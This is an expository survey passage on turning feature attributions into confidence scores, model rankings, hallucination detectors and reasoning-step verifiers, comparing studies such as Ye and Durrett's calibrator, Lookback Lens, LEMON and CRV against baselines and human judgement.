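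The curve plots the average F1 of the kept answers as coverage grows, starting with the answers the calibrator scores highest. Suppose two of four answers are right. If the calibrator ranks the right ones first, the average F1 is 100, 100, 67 and 50 as it keeps one, two, three and four answers. If it ranks them last, the average is 0, 0, 33 and 50. Both curves end at 50 because a calibrator doesn't change any answers, but the better ranking has far more area under its curve.

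The area also has an upper limit, which depends on the average F1 over all answers. If that average is p, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over the top-ranked share c cannot exceed 1 or p/c, so the area cannot exceed p(1 − ln p). On SQuAD-Adv, the set with misleading sentences, p was 0.68, so a random ranking would have an area of about 68 out of 100 and a perfect one no more than 94.

The table gives the results of Ye and Durrett's question-answering experiments, averaged over 20 random choices of training examples. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with text from the web, and HotpotQA contains questions that often need several steps of reasoning.

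| Test set | Method | Accuracy | Area | F1 at 25% coverage | F1 at 50% | F1 at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | Confidence alone | 62.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| SQuAD-Adv | BowProp | 63.6 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| SQuAD-Adv | Calibrator with LIME | 70.3 | 83.9 | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.9 |
| TriviaQA | Confidence alone | 67.0 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | BowProp | 71.2 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
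| TriviaQA | Calibrator with LIME | 72.0 | 78.7 | 85.4 | 79.6 | 72.3 |
| HotpotQA | Confidence alone | 63.1 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| HotpotQA | BowProp | 64.7 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| HotpotQA | Calibrator with LIME | 65.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 73.8 |

On SQuAD-Adv the attributions made a large difference. The model's answers were exactly right 62.1% of the time, so a calibrator that accepted every answer would have been about as accurate as BowProp. With attributions, a system that answered only the quarter of the questions rated most likely to be answered correctly had an average F1 of 92.3, almost the same as the model's average on ordinary SQuAD questions.

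On the other two sets, the attributions added only 1.1 and 1.6 points of area. These gains were fairly consistent across the 20 runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. The ceiling was about 92 for TriviaQA and 94 for HotpotQA, so it doesn't explain the small gains.

A more likely explanation is that SQuAD-Adv suits the method unusually well. Its misleading sentences typically contain the wrong name, so a model misled by them has probably given the right name too little weight. The SQuAD-Adv calibrator relied most on two features, the attributions to proper nouns in the question and to verbs in the passage. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the most important feature was the model's confidence. The strongest evidence for the calibrator therefore comes from a test where nearly all the errors have the same cause, which the heuristics happen to describe.

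SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all three sets. Ye and Durrett suggest this is because SHAP gives high weight to copies of the passage with only a few visible words, and such copies may be meaningless.

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, repeated the experiment on six unfamiliar datasets with five attribution methods. On SQuAD-Adv, the calibrator reached 75.0% accuracy with SHAP but only 65% to 66% with the four methods based on attention or gradients. On each of the other five datasets, the five methods gave accuracies within two points of one another. The attributions may all have carried the same useful information, or most of the benefit may have come from the properties and the attributions hardly mattered. Sachdeva and colleagues had no control like BowProp to distinguish these explanations.

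They also objected that adding up attributions by part of speech discards the meaning of the words. When they added numerical representations of the most important words to the calibrator's inputs, its accuracy with SHAP rose by about four points on SQuAD-Adv but changed by little more than a point at most on the other sets.

All of these results concern RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that picks its answer out of the passage. They are now dated, and a current model would make fewer and different mistakes. The comparison with BowProp is still a useful test of such a method, but the size of the gains may not be the same for newer models.

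### When judging the model means solving the task

Ye and Durrett also tested the calibrator on tasks with two possible answers. They took a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another and applied it to QNLI, where it had to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and to MRPC, where it had to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The model was right 50.5% of the time on QNLI, about the same as guessing at random, and 57.2% of the time on MRPC, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 65%.

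| Method | Accuracy on QNLI | Accuracy on MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| BowProp | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| Calibrator with LIME | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| Calibrator with SHAP | 74.2 | 73.5 |

Ye and Durrett point out that with two possible answers, predicting whether the model is correct is equivalent to solving the task. If the answers are coded as 0 and 1 and the model's answer is ŷ, the true answer should be ŷ when the calibrator predicts that the model is correct and 1 − ŷ when it predicts that the model is wrong. The calibrator's inputs include the model's class probabilities, which are enough to make this conversion in either direction.

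That makes the scores hard to interpret as judgements of the model. A classifier could count the nouns that the question and the sentence share, guess "yes" if there are many, and reject the model's answer whenever it differs from the guess. It would seem to judge the model well without using information about how the model reached its answer. BowProp may have done something similar on QNLI, since it reached 74.0% without attributions, and counts of shared nouns were among the most important features of the full calibrator. Adding attributions improved the score by only 1.0 point on QNLI and 1.8 points on MRPC.

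This problem is less severe when the model chooses its answer from a passage. Rejecting 1931 as the opening date of the Aldermere bridge doesn't reveal which other words in the passage are the right answer.

### Small samples, new domains and fine-tuning

Labelled examples are often scarce, so Ye and Durrett also trained the calibrator on only 100. Its area on SQuAD-Adv fell from 83.9 to 78.7 but remained above BowProp's 75.0. With 100 examples, BowProp and the calibrator from Kamath and colleagues did worse than the model's unaided confidence on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The calibrator with LIME still did better than the model's unaided confidence, but by only 0.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on HotpotQA.

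A company might also want to reuse a calibrator on a new kind of question without labelling new examples. This worked between the two more realistic sets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. A calibrator trained on HotpotQA reached an area of 77.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 76.7 for the model's confidence, and one trained on TriviaQA reached 77.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.7. Reuse failed whenever one of the two sets was SQuAD-Adv. A calibrator trained on SQuAD-Adv reached only 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, about four points below the model's confidence, because it had learned rules that held for one kind of trap and were misleading elsewhere.

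In another experiment, the calibrator did work on misleading passages, though it had seen none in training. Ye and Durrett trained it on a mix of ordinary SQuAD and TriviaQA questions and tested it on a mix of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv. The area was 90.9 with LIME, 85.3 with BowProp and 85.0 with confidence alone. Ordinary and misleading SQuAD passages are alike in length and vocabulary, so the simpler features were of little use for distinguishing them. The calibrator may have succeeded because it had learned from ordinary SQuAD questions what the attributions of a sound answer look like.

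Someone with access to the model's weights can instead use the 500 labelled examples to fine-tune the model. Ye and Durrett did this and ranked the fine-tuned model's answers by its confidence. The area was 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 83.9 and 78.2 for the calibrator. On TriviaQA the calibrator was slightly better, with 78.7 against 77.6. Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because it also corrected some answers, whereas a calibrator can only withhold them, but a user wouldn't care where the improvement came from. On QNLI and MRPC, fine-tuning was more accurate by more than five points.

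### Other ways to turn attributions into confidence

A program can also compare attributions across several models, without needing heuristics about what a prediction should be based on. In *Stacking With Auxiliary Features for Visual Question Answering*, Rajani and Mooney (2018) combined three models that answered questions about photographs. A classifier decided whether to accept each proposed answer, using the models' confidence and features of the question and the image. It also used how closely each pair of models agreed on which parts of the photograph mattered, measured by ranking the pixels of each saliency map by importance and correlating the rankings.

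The agreement features are based on the idea that an answer deserves more trust when models reach it using the same region of the image. Adding them raised the accuracy of the combined system from 65.54% to 67.26%. However, models trained on the same data can learn the same flaw, and the agreement features would then raise the trust given to a flawed answer. If all three maps highlighted the sky for a question about the colour of a vase, a person who knows that the sky is irrelevant could spot the fault.

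In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) also took their cue from how people read attributions, but used it to train the model itself. If no words in an input point strongly to any class, they reasoned, the model should not be very confident. Their method, CME, compares pairs of training examples in which the model gets example i wrong and example j right. For each example it computes t, the overall size of the attributions multiplied by the model's confidence, and adds a penalty of

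max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ)²

to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is zero unless the wrong prediction has the larger t.

Li and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 70 right, the gap is 10 points. For BERT, another language model of RoBERTa's generation, CME reduced the gap from 2.54 to 1.11 points on a familiar test of whether one sentence implies another. On an unfamiliar test of commonsense reasoning, the gap fell only from 12.62 to 11.64. When they also rescaled all of the model's confidence scores by a single factor, the gap on that test was 2.11 with CME and 12.83 without it. CME adds no computation when the model is in use, but it requires control over the model's training. They did not compare it with Ye and Durrett's calibrator because the calibrator's attributions would have taken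 too much computation.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, later grouped attributions by part of speech to detect hallucinations in answers written by language models. They define hallucinations as statements inconsistent with the documents supplied to the model. Their program divides the probability of each word in the answer among seven sources, including the question, the documents, the words already written and the model's internal layers. It then combines these contributions by part of speech and passes them to a detector. Lu and colleagues explain that relying on the model's internal knowledge is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name.

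Some of the patterns their detector uses would make sense to a lay reader, such as nouns to which the documents contributed little. Others would not, such as numerals to which the final normalisation layer contributed too much. This layer rescales the model's internal values just before the model selects a word. Lu and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on five open models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but a detector that relies on normalisation layers no longer imitates a person reading an explanation.

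*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) describes a related method based on the observation that hallucinated passages tend to draw more on the model's own earlier text and less on the retrieved documents. A language model reads each part of the answer with the text that part drew on, then labels the part as sound or hallucinated. The method flags the whole answer if the share of hallucinated parts exceeds a user-set threshold.

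### The cost of masking

Ye and Durrett's method queries the model 2,048 times for each question and about 512 times for each pair of sentences. Training on 500 questions therefore takes just over a million queries, and each new question takes another 2,048. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that this limits the method, and consider it best suited to users who pay for access to a model but not for each query.

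For anyone who pays by the query, a person may be cheaper than the calibrator. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study of questions about photographs, each response from an online worker cost about 3.4 cents. The calibrator would cost less than that only if each query cost less than 0.0017 cents. This comparison is rough, since it ignores the time needed to recruit workers and a program's ability to run at any hour.

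Attributions from gradients or attention need far fewer runs of the model than SHAP, and they were about as useful on most of the datasets that Sachdeva and colleagues tested. However, they require access to the model's internals, and someone with that access can usually fine-tune the model instead.

### Whether the calibrator judges as people do

Ye and Durrett say their method was inspired by studies of forward simulation, including those by Chandrasekaran and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal, but their calibrator predicts correctness instead. When workers in the photograph study predicted correctness, explanations did not significantly help them. If the calibrator makes good use of attributions, it does what people in these studies mostly failed to do.

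The best evidence that the calibrator resembles a human judge is its reliance on names in SQuAD-Adv. Ye and Durrett note that this matches their own understanding of the task, and a careful reader would apply the same rule to the bridge question. Other features look less human. The five most important features on MRPC included the attributions to symbols that appear in both sentences, which few people would think of checking. Even when the calibrator and a person use the same intuitive feature, this is weak evidence that they would reach the same verdicts, because the forest combines that feature with 162 other numbers.

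People can also read the passage and check the answer against it. The calibrator receives only totals, counts, lengths and probabilities, so it could miss errors that are obvious to a reader and catch others that a reader would overlook.

No published study appears to have compared such a calibrator with human judgement on the same predictions. Ye and Durrett report no human comparison in their main text or appendices. Sachdeva and colleagues did use human raters, but to check the quality of questions they generated as training data.

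*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) comes closer, since two people independently classified attributions for language model failures. On 21 cases from an instruction-following test, they initially agreed 71.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.0% to 86.2%). After they discussed what the categories meant, their agreement on this kind of classification rose to 88.2%. The study based its own analysis on their labels, and the agreement figures compare one person with another. The figures suggest that anyone comparing a calibrator with people should first agree with those people on what counts as a sound attribution.

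Such a comparison would be most informative on predictions where BowProp and the full calibrator disagree, because the attributions changed the result there. One group would see the question, the passage, the model's answer and the attributions, and another group would see everything except the attributions. If people use attributions as the calibrator does, the group that sees them should agree with the full calibrator more often than the other group does.

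## The same recipe for whole models and for language models' reasoning

Ye and Durrett's calibrator learns from 500 labelled examples what a high attribution on a name indicates. A person can also write that rule by hand, which makes it clear how the heuristic leads to the verdict. Researchers have used such rules to predict how a model will respond to changes in its input and to rank whole models. More recent work on language models still uses a small classifier, but its inputs are measurements of the model's internals.

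### Hand-written rules about a model's behaviour

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) describes a model asked whether two films were both documentaries. The model correctly answered yes, and two attribution methods gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the descriptions of both films. A reader would probably conclude that the model had compared the two words. But when Ye and colleagues replaced one or both words with "romance", the model still answered yes.

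They turned this kind of check into a test of attribution methods. For each question, they collected edited versions of the passage and recorded whether the model's answer changed. A rule then predicted whether the answer would change, using only the attributions for the original question. It added up the attributions of certain words and compared the total with a threshold. As in forward simulation, the target is the model's output, but the prediction comes from a rule that doesn't receive the edited passage.

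Each of three kinds of question had its own rule:

- **Comparisons.** These HotpotQA questions ask, for example, whether two astronauts are both from Germany. If the words to be compared ("French" and "German") have a high total, the rule predicts that changing them will change the answer.
- **Two-step questions.** These HotpotQA questions have a main clause, such as "What government position is held by the woman", and a second part that identifies the woman. If most of the question's attribution falls on the main clause, the rule predicts that a sentence about another woman's position will mislead the model.
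- **SQuAD-Adv questions.** If the proper nouns and numbers in the question have a high total, the rule predicts that the model will resist misleading sentences.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

| Basis of the prediction | Comparisons | Two-step | SQuAD-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
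| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Rule with LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| Rule with SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Rule with pairwise attributions | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Ye and colleagues' pairwise method scores pairs of words by measuring how the output depends on the connections between them inside the model, one layer at a time. This suits question answering, where the model has to match words in the question with words in the passage.

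These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions. The HotpotQA sets also had only 50 questions each, so the gap between 78% and 76% is a single question. The SQuAD-Adv result is more reliable because it is based on 276 questions. It suggests that the rule about names, applied mechanically, helps predict whether a model can be misled, but is still wrong about three times in ten.

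Rules of this kind couldn't predict some of the model's behaviour. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer. They suspect it had learned where in the text answers tend to appear, and attributions to words can't show this.

### Ranking models from ten examples

A developer may have several models that do equally well on familiar data and want to know which will do best on a new kind. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, studied this problem for a developer who has only ten labelled examples of the new data. Their method starts from a shortcut that the developer suspects the models of using. A formula turns each model's attributions into a score for how much it relies on the shortcut, and the developer averages the score over the ten examples:

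F(M) = (1/t) Σ f(xⱼ, φⱼ)

Here t is the number of examples, φⱼ is the list of model M's attributions for example xⱼ, and f is the formula for the suspected shortcut. The model with the highest average ranks last.

One such shortcut occurs in textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. A model may learn to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This shortcut fails for "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" and "The manager knew the athlete", because the manager may never have met the athlete. Singhal and colleagues added up the attributions of the shared words for three models.

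| Model | Total for the shared words | Model's answer | Predicted rank | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.31 | wrong | 3 | 3 |
| M2 | 0.253 | wrong | 2 | 2 |
| M3 | −0.04 | right | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy on this pair cannot separate M1 from M2, but the totals put all three models in the right order. Averaging with a second pair could nearly erase the gap between M1 and M2. If the second pair gave totals of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.02, the averages would be 0.280, 0.277 and −0.010.

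To test the method, Singhal and colleagues drew several hundred random samples of ten examples and measured how often the score ranked two models correctly. Guessing would succeed half the time. For most tests, they made models of different quality by fine-tuning copies of one model on different amounts or kinds of data from the new test set.

They began with an artificial dataset called MSGS. In one version, every training sentence with the label 1 contains both the word "the" and an irregular past-tense verb such as "drew", so a model can learn to rely on either. In the test sentences, the label depends on the verb, and relying on "the" gives the wrong answer. The score was the total attribution of the verb and the two words on each side of it, with the sign reversed, so a model that ignored the verb scored high. Two other versions used a main verb ending in "-ing" or an adjective in place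 of the irregular verb. The table gives the percentage of correct rankings.

| Feature the model should use | Accuracy on ten examples | Score with LIME | Score with SHAP | Score with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular verb (MORPH) | 90.9 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| "-ing" verb (VERB) | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| Adjective (ADJECT) | 89.9 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 87.4 |

The score with LIME beat accuracy on all three, and the difference was statistically significant for MORPH and ADJECT. But the gains were small, even though the test heavily favoured the method. Singhal and colleagues note that whoever wrote these scores almost had to know the rule that generated the data.

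They then used two more realistic test sets. HANS contains sentence pairs that defeat shortcuts in entailment. In one part, the two sentences share words, as in the example about the manager. Another part has pairs such as "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists" and "The doctors ran". The score for these pairs used the attribution of words like "unless". PAWS tests paraphrase detection with pairs that differ mainly in word order, such as a question about good people becoming bad and one about bad people becoming good. Its score was the average attribution of the swapped words.

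| Test set | Accuracy on ten examples | Score with SHAP | Score with LIME | Score with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7 | 91.4 | 98.2 | 85.6 |
| HANS, shared words | 90.6 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| HANS, "unless" and similar words | 81.6 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

The tailored scores did better than accuracy in only four of these nine comparisons. SHAP did better on all three sets, but Singhal and colleagues featured it because it had performed best in these experiments. A developer who picked an attribution method in advance could easily have got a worse ranking than from plain accuracy.

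Choosing the wrong score reduced accuracy more. General-purpose scores, such as the difference between the two sentences' total attributions, ranked between 50% and 75% of pairs correctly with SHAP. A second score written specifically for PAWS reached only 76.2%.

### Why accuracy was hard to beat

Ten examples are enough to tell apart models whose accuracy differs a lot. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, and their mistakes are independent, the better one will get more answers right in about 97% of samples of ten. Many of the comparisons were of this kind. On MORPH, for example, accuracy on the full test set ranged from 0% to 98%.

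Most of the test sets also consist of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that uses the shortcut gets these examples wrong, so accuracy already measures what the attribution score is meant to detect.

Attributions were more useful for models that were close in accuracy. Two of the MORPH models were right 95% and 98% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would tie on more than half of all samples of ten examples. Accuracy ranked them correctly 58% of the time, and the attribution score did so every time. The score doesn't use the true answers, so a developer could compute it on unlabelled examples. Singhal and colleagues found similar results with five, ten and 20 examples.

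The method's results were harder to interpret when the models had different architectures. Accuracy ranked only 61.0% of these pairs correctly, while two general-purpose scores ranked about 83% correctly. But each test set had only three such pairs, and on PAWS the scores often ranked the same model higher whichever ten examples they used. The difference in total attributions always ranked a DeBERTa model with about 72% accuracy above two versions of RoBERTa. This was right for the version with about 70% accuracy and wrong for the one with about 83%. The score reflected a stable difference between the architectures that had little to do with which model was better.

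In all of these tests, someone had to know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found that people often fail to notice an unknown irrelevant cue in saliency maps. A hand-written score does not solve that problem, because it can check many models only for a shortcut that somebody has already described. Singhal and colleagues sensibly suggest that once a developer has confirmed that a score ranks models well on some kind of data, they can apply it to new models on the same data.

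### Detecting unsupported text from attention

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also tried to detect hallucinated (unsupported) text from how much a language model draws on its own earlier words instead of the supplied document.

They measured this with attention weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its attention weights set how much each earlier token feeds into the next one. Separate units called attention heads compute these weights. Llama-2-7B, the model in most of these experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The model computes the weights anyway, so the method avoids the thousands of masked copies that the calibrator needs.

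For each head, Chuang and colleagues calculated a lookback ratio:

LR = A(document) / [A(document) + A(new)]

A(document) is the average attention weight on the tokens the model received, including the document, and A(new) is the average on the tokens it has written so far. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on 200 document tokens and 40% on 20 new ones. The averages are 0.003 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.13. The ratio is low even though most of the attention went to the document, because each new token received more attention on average than each document token.

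A logistic regression takes the 1,024 ratios, averaged over a stretch of text, as inputs. It multiplies each ratio by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the text is supported. GPT-4o supplied the labels by marking unsupported passages in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions.

The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability, as a percentage, that a detector scores a randomly chosen supported passage better than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing would score 50. The hidden-state detector used the model's internal representation at layer 28, and the entailment model was an existing program that compares the generated text with the document.

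| Detector | Trained and tested on answers | Trained and tested on summaries | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 91.2 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Hidden states | 91.4 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Entailment model (not trained on these tasks) | – | – | 76.6 | 58.6 |

These tests used passages that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported. In normal use nobody has marked the boundaries, so Chuang and colleagues also tested the detectors on chunks of eight tokens. Within a single task, the hidden-state detector was clearly better, scoring 97.3 and 95.2 against 87.1 and 85.3 for Lookback Lens. When tested on the other task, the hidden-state detector fell to 58 to 59 and Lookback Lens to about 66. Lookback Lens is probably the better choice for unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy there is modest.

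The idea behind the ratio would make sense to a person, but the trained detector does not apply it consistently. More attention to the document made the detector more likely to judge the text supported for some heads, and less likely for others. The detector needed both kinds of head. On summaries, a detector trained on answers scored 82.8 with the 100 most heavily weighted heads, regardless of kind, but only about 75 with 100 heads of one kind. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the text consistent with what the model has already written. That may be right, but a person judging a summary wouldn't count attention to the document against the summary.

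### Moving a detector to a new model

A detector built on particular heads cannot be applied directly to another model. Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads, which do not correspond to the 1,024 in the smaller version. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to estimate the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. With this conversion, the detector scored 73.5 and 78.2 on the larger model when the task also changed, while detectors trained on the larger model scored 84.0 and 84.3.

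Those two models belong to the same family. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. For one unsupported token, they found almost no correlation (0.04) between the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions. They then trained Lookback Lens on five of six models and tested it on the sixth, using each model in turn as the test model. The average score was 51.5, barely better than guessing.

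Their own detector, LEMON, is a neural network whose output is the same however the heads within a layer are numbered. Its input is a graph of the text, with tokens as nodes and attention weights describing the links between them, plus the probability the model gave each token. In the same test it scored 69.4, compared with 59.8 for token probabilities alone and 57.1 for Lookback Lens with an added step to match up the heads. A version that depended on the order of the heads scored 58.7, so most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring that order.

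LEMON also transferred to questions that models answered from memory, without a document. It averaged 67.7 across ten combinations of dataset and model, against 53.8 for token probabilities, though a score below 70 still means many missed errors or false alarms. It can score a response as the model writes it, and on Llama-2-13B its better version added about 6% to the running time. None of the models tested had more than 13 billion parameters.

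Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave up the explicit rule to make their detector, LEMON, portable. LEMON learns which patterns of attention matter, whereas Lookback Lens starts from a ratio that a person could explain.

### Checking reasoning steps with attribution graphs

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to predict whether each step was correct from the computation that produced it. Their method, CRV, works as follows on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

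1. It replaces one component of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to produce nearly the same output using a few active features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once. Some have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
2. After each reasoning step, it traces the model's output backwards to build an attribution graph. The nodes are input tokens, active features and possible next tokens, and each link records how much one node contributed to another. An ordinary attribution covers only the input, while the graph also covers the stages in between.
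3. It keeps the nodes and links responsible for most of the influence on the output (80%, for example) and describes the graph with a list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly and in which layers, how densely the nodes are connected, and the length of the shortest path from input to output. The list also includes the probability of the most likely next token.
4. A gradient boosting classifier, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, predicts whether the step is correct.

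Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on logical expressions made of "true" and "false", on arithmetic, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. Scores are again AUROC.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best baseline | CRV, trained on the same task | CRV, best score when trained on one other task | CRV, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
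| Logic | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 | 69.6 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 70.6 |

CRV clearly beat the baselines on tasks it was trained on, but it transferred poorly between tasks, much as the calibrator did between SQuAD-Adv and other questions. When trained on logic and tested on GSM8K, it scored 44.4, worse than guessing.

Even with its high score on arithmetic, CRV would raise many false alarms, because so few steps are wrong. At the setting that catches 95% of the errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and flag about 3,660 correct steps. On GSM8K, the corresponding false alarm rate was 80%.

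None of the baselines use the text of the step, which a person would read to check whether 14 + 7 is 21. CRV also takes far more compute than the baselines. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and present CRV as a tool for studying errors, not a practical verifier.

The graph can help explain an individual mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly worked out that 5 + 9 is 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues found a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and ran the model again, it added 7 to 14 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a multiplication feature. Two successes are too few to tell how often this would work, but they are better evidence of what caused these errors than a correlation would be.

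Here, people interpreted the features after CRV had flagged a possible error. The classifier receives only summary numbers and doesn't check whether, for example, an addition feature was active when the model needed to add. Such a check would be the closest equivalent of the rule that the names in a question should matter. Zhao and colleagues suggest such rules as future work.

### Human judgement in the labels

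The inputs to Lookback Lens and CRV were chosen because they predict errors, and few people would accept or reject a sum because of a graph's density. As with the calibrator, a high score is therefore not evidence of agreement with people.

Both studies compared their labels with human judgement. Chuang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's annotations on 70 summaries and found that 97% were consistent with human judgement. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to judge reasoning steps and compared its judgements with those of four of the researchers on about 700 logic and arithmetic steps. The model agreed with people on 84.1% of the steps, but κ was only 0.26. Two people agreed with each other on 87.3%, with a κ of 0.42.

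Because most steps were correct, these figures imply about 78% agreement by chance alone. Most disagreements concerned steps that followed an earlier mistake, where a calculation could be valid in itself but start from a wrong number. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first error. For logic and arithmetic, they also kept only the labels on which the judge and a separate program agreed.

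For GSM8K they had no such program, so they reviewed a subset of the judge's labels by hand and then relied on the judge. A verifier with a perfect score on GSM8K would match all of the judge's labels, so it would agree with people only as often as the judge does.

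## Explanation scores compared with human judgements

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score explanations with formulas instead of asking people. These scores are the simplest proxies for human judgement, and developers often use them to choose between explanation methods.

### Deletion, overlap and sparsity

A deletion score tests whether the words that an explanation ranks highest matter to the model. A program deletes them one at a time, starting with the highest, and records how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. One common version is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the falls over the first K deletions:

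AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k words)]

The sum runs from k = 1 to K, and f is the model's confidence. For example, suppose the model rates the review "not bad film" positive with a confidence of 0.80, and an explanation ranks "not" first and "bad" second. Deleting "not" lowers the confidence to 0.10, a fall of 0.70. Deleting "bad" as well brings it to 0.50, a fall of 0.30 from the original confidence. With K = 2, the AOPC is (0.70 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.33. A related score, the switching point, is the share of words that must be deleted before the predicted class changes. Here it is one in three, because deleting "not" changes the class. Good explanations should have a high AOPC and a low switching point.

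The same example shows a weakness of AOPC: the score improves when an explanation ranks "film" above "bad", even though "film" never changes this model's output. An explanation that ranked "film" second would have an AOPC of 0.47, because removing "film" after "not" leaves the confidence at 0.10.

An overlap score compares the highlighted part of an input with a part that a person has marked. Suppose someone draws a box of 100 squares around the dog in a photograph, and a saliency map highlights 80 squares, 60 of them inside the box. The intersection over union (IoU) is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5. A simpler score, the pointing game, counts a hit if the map's brightest point falls inside the box. Either score is a fair test of the map only if the model uses the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that if the model relies on something else, a map that highlights the object scores well even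 though it misrepresents what the model uses.

Sparsity measures how few features an explanation uses. It can be a count of those features or the ratio Σ|φᵢ| / √(Σφᵢ²), which is lower when a few features have most of the attribution. SHAP's attributions for "not bad film" were 0.30, 0 and 0, which gives the lowest possible ratio, 1. LIME's were 0.54, 0.24 and 0, which gives 1.32. Three equal attributions would give 1.73. Sparse explanations should be easier to read, but they can still be wrong.

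*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that people can judge only how plausible an explanation is, and that their judgement should not be used to test whether it reflects the model faithfully. On this view, a deletion score may differ from human judgements and still measure faithfulness well. The difference is a problem for anyone who uses the score as evidence that an explanation will help people.

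### Deletion scores and forward simulation

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) tested deletion scores against people's performance. Online workers read a movie review or a newsgroup post with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed how a small neural network had classified it. The highlights came from LIME, from gradients, from omission (deleting one word at a time and measuring the effect) or from random choice. Five workers judged each explanation, for a total of 15,300 judgements at three cents each.

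The table gives Spearman's ρ between an explanation's AOPC and the share of workers who guessed the model's output correctly. "Positive" means a favourable review or, in the newsgroup data, one of the two newsgroups.

| Model's prediction | Movie reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Negative, correct | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Positive, wrong | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Negative, wrong | 0.37 | 0.34 |

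The correlations were highest when the model was wrong and workers could not succeed just by reading the text. On newsgroup posts that the model correctly classified as positive, workers guessed right 66% of the time with ten random words and 65% with ten words chosen by omission.

The averages for whole methods agreed much better.

| Highlights | AOPC, reviews | Correct guesses, reviews | AOPC, posts | Correct guesses, posts |
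|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0083 | 52.2% | 0.0110 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.2125 | 79.8% | 0.1279 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.2425 | 85.1% | 0.1391 | 76.1% |
| Omission | 0.2440 | 86.8% | 0.1422 | 74.4% |
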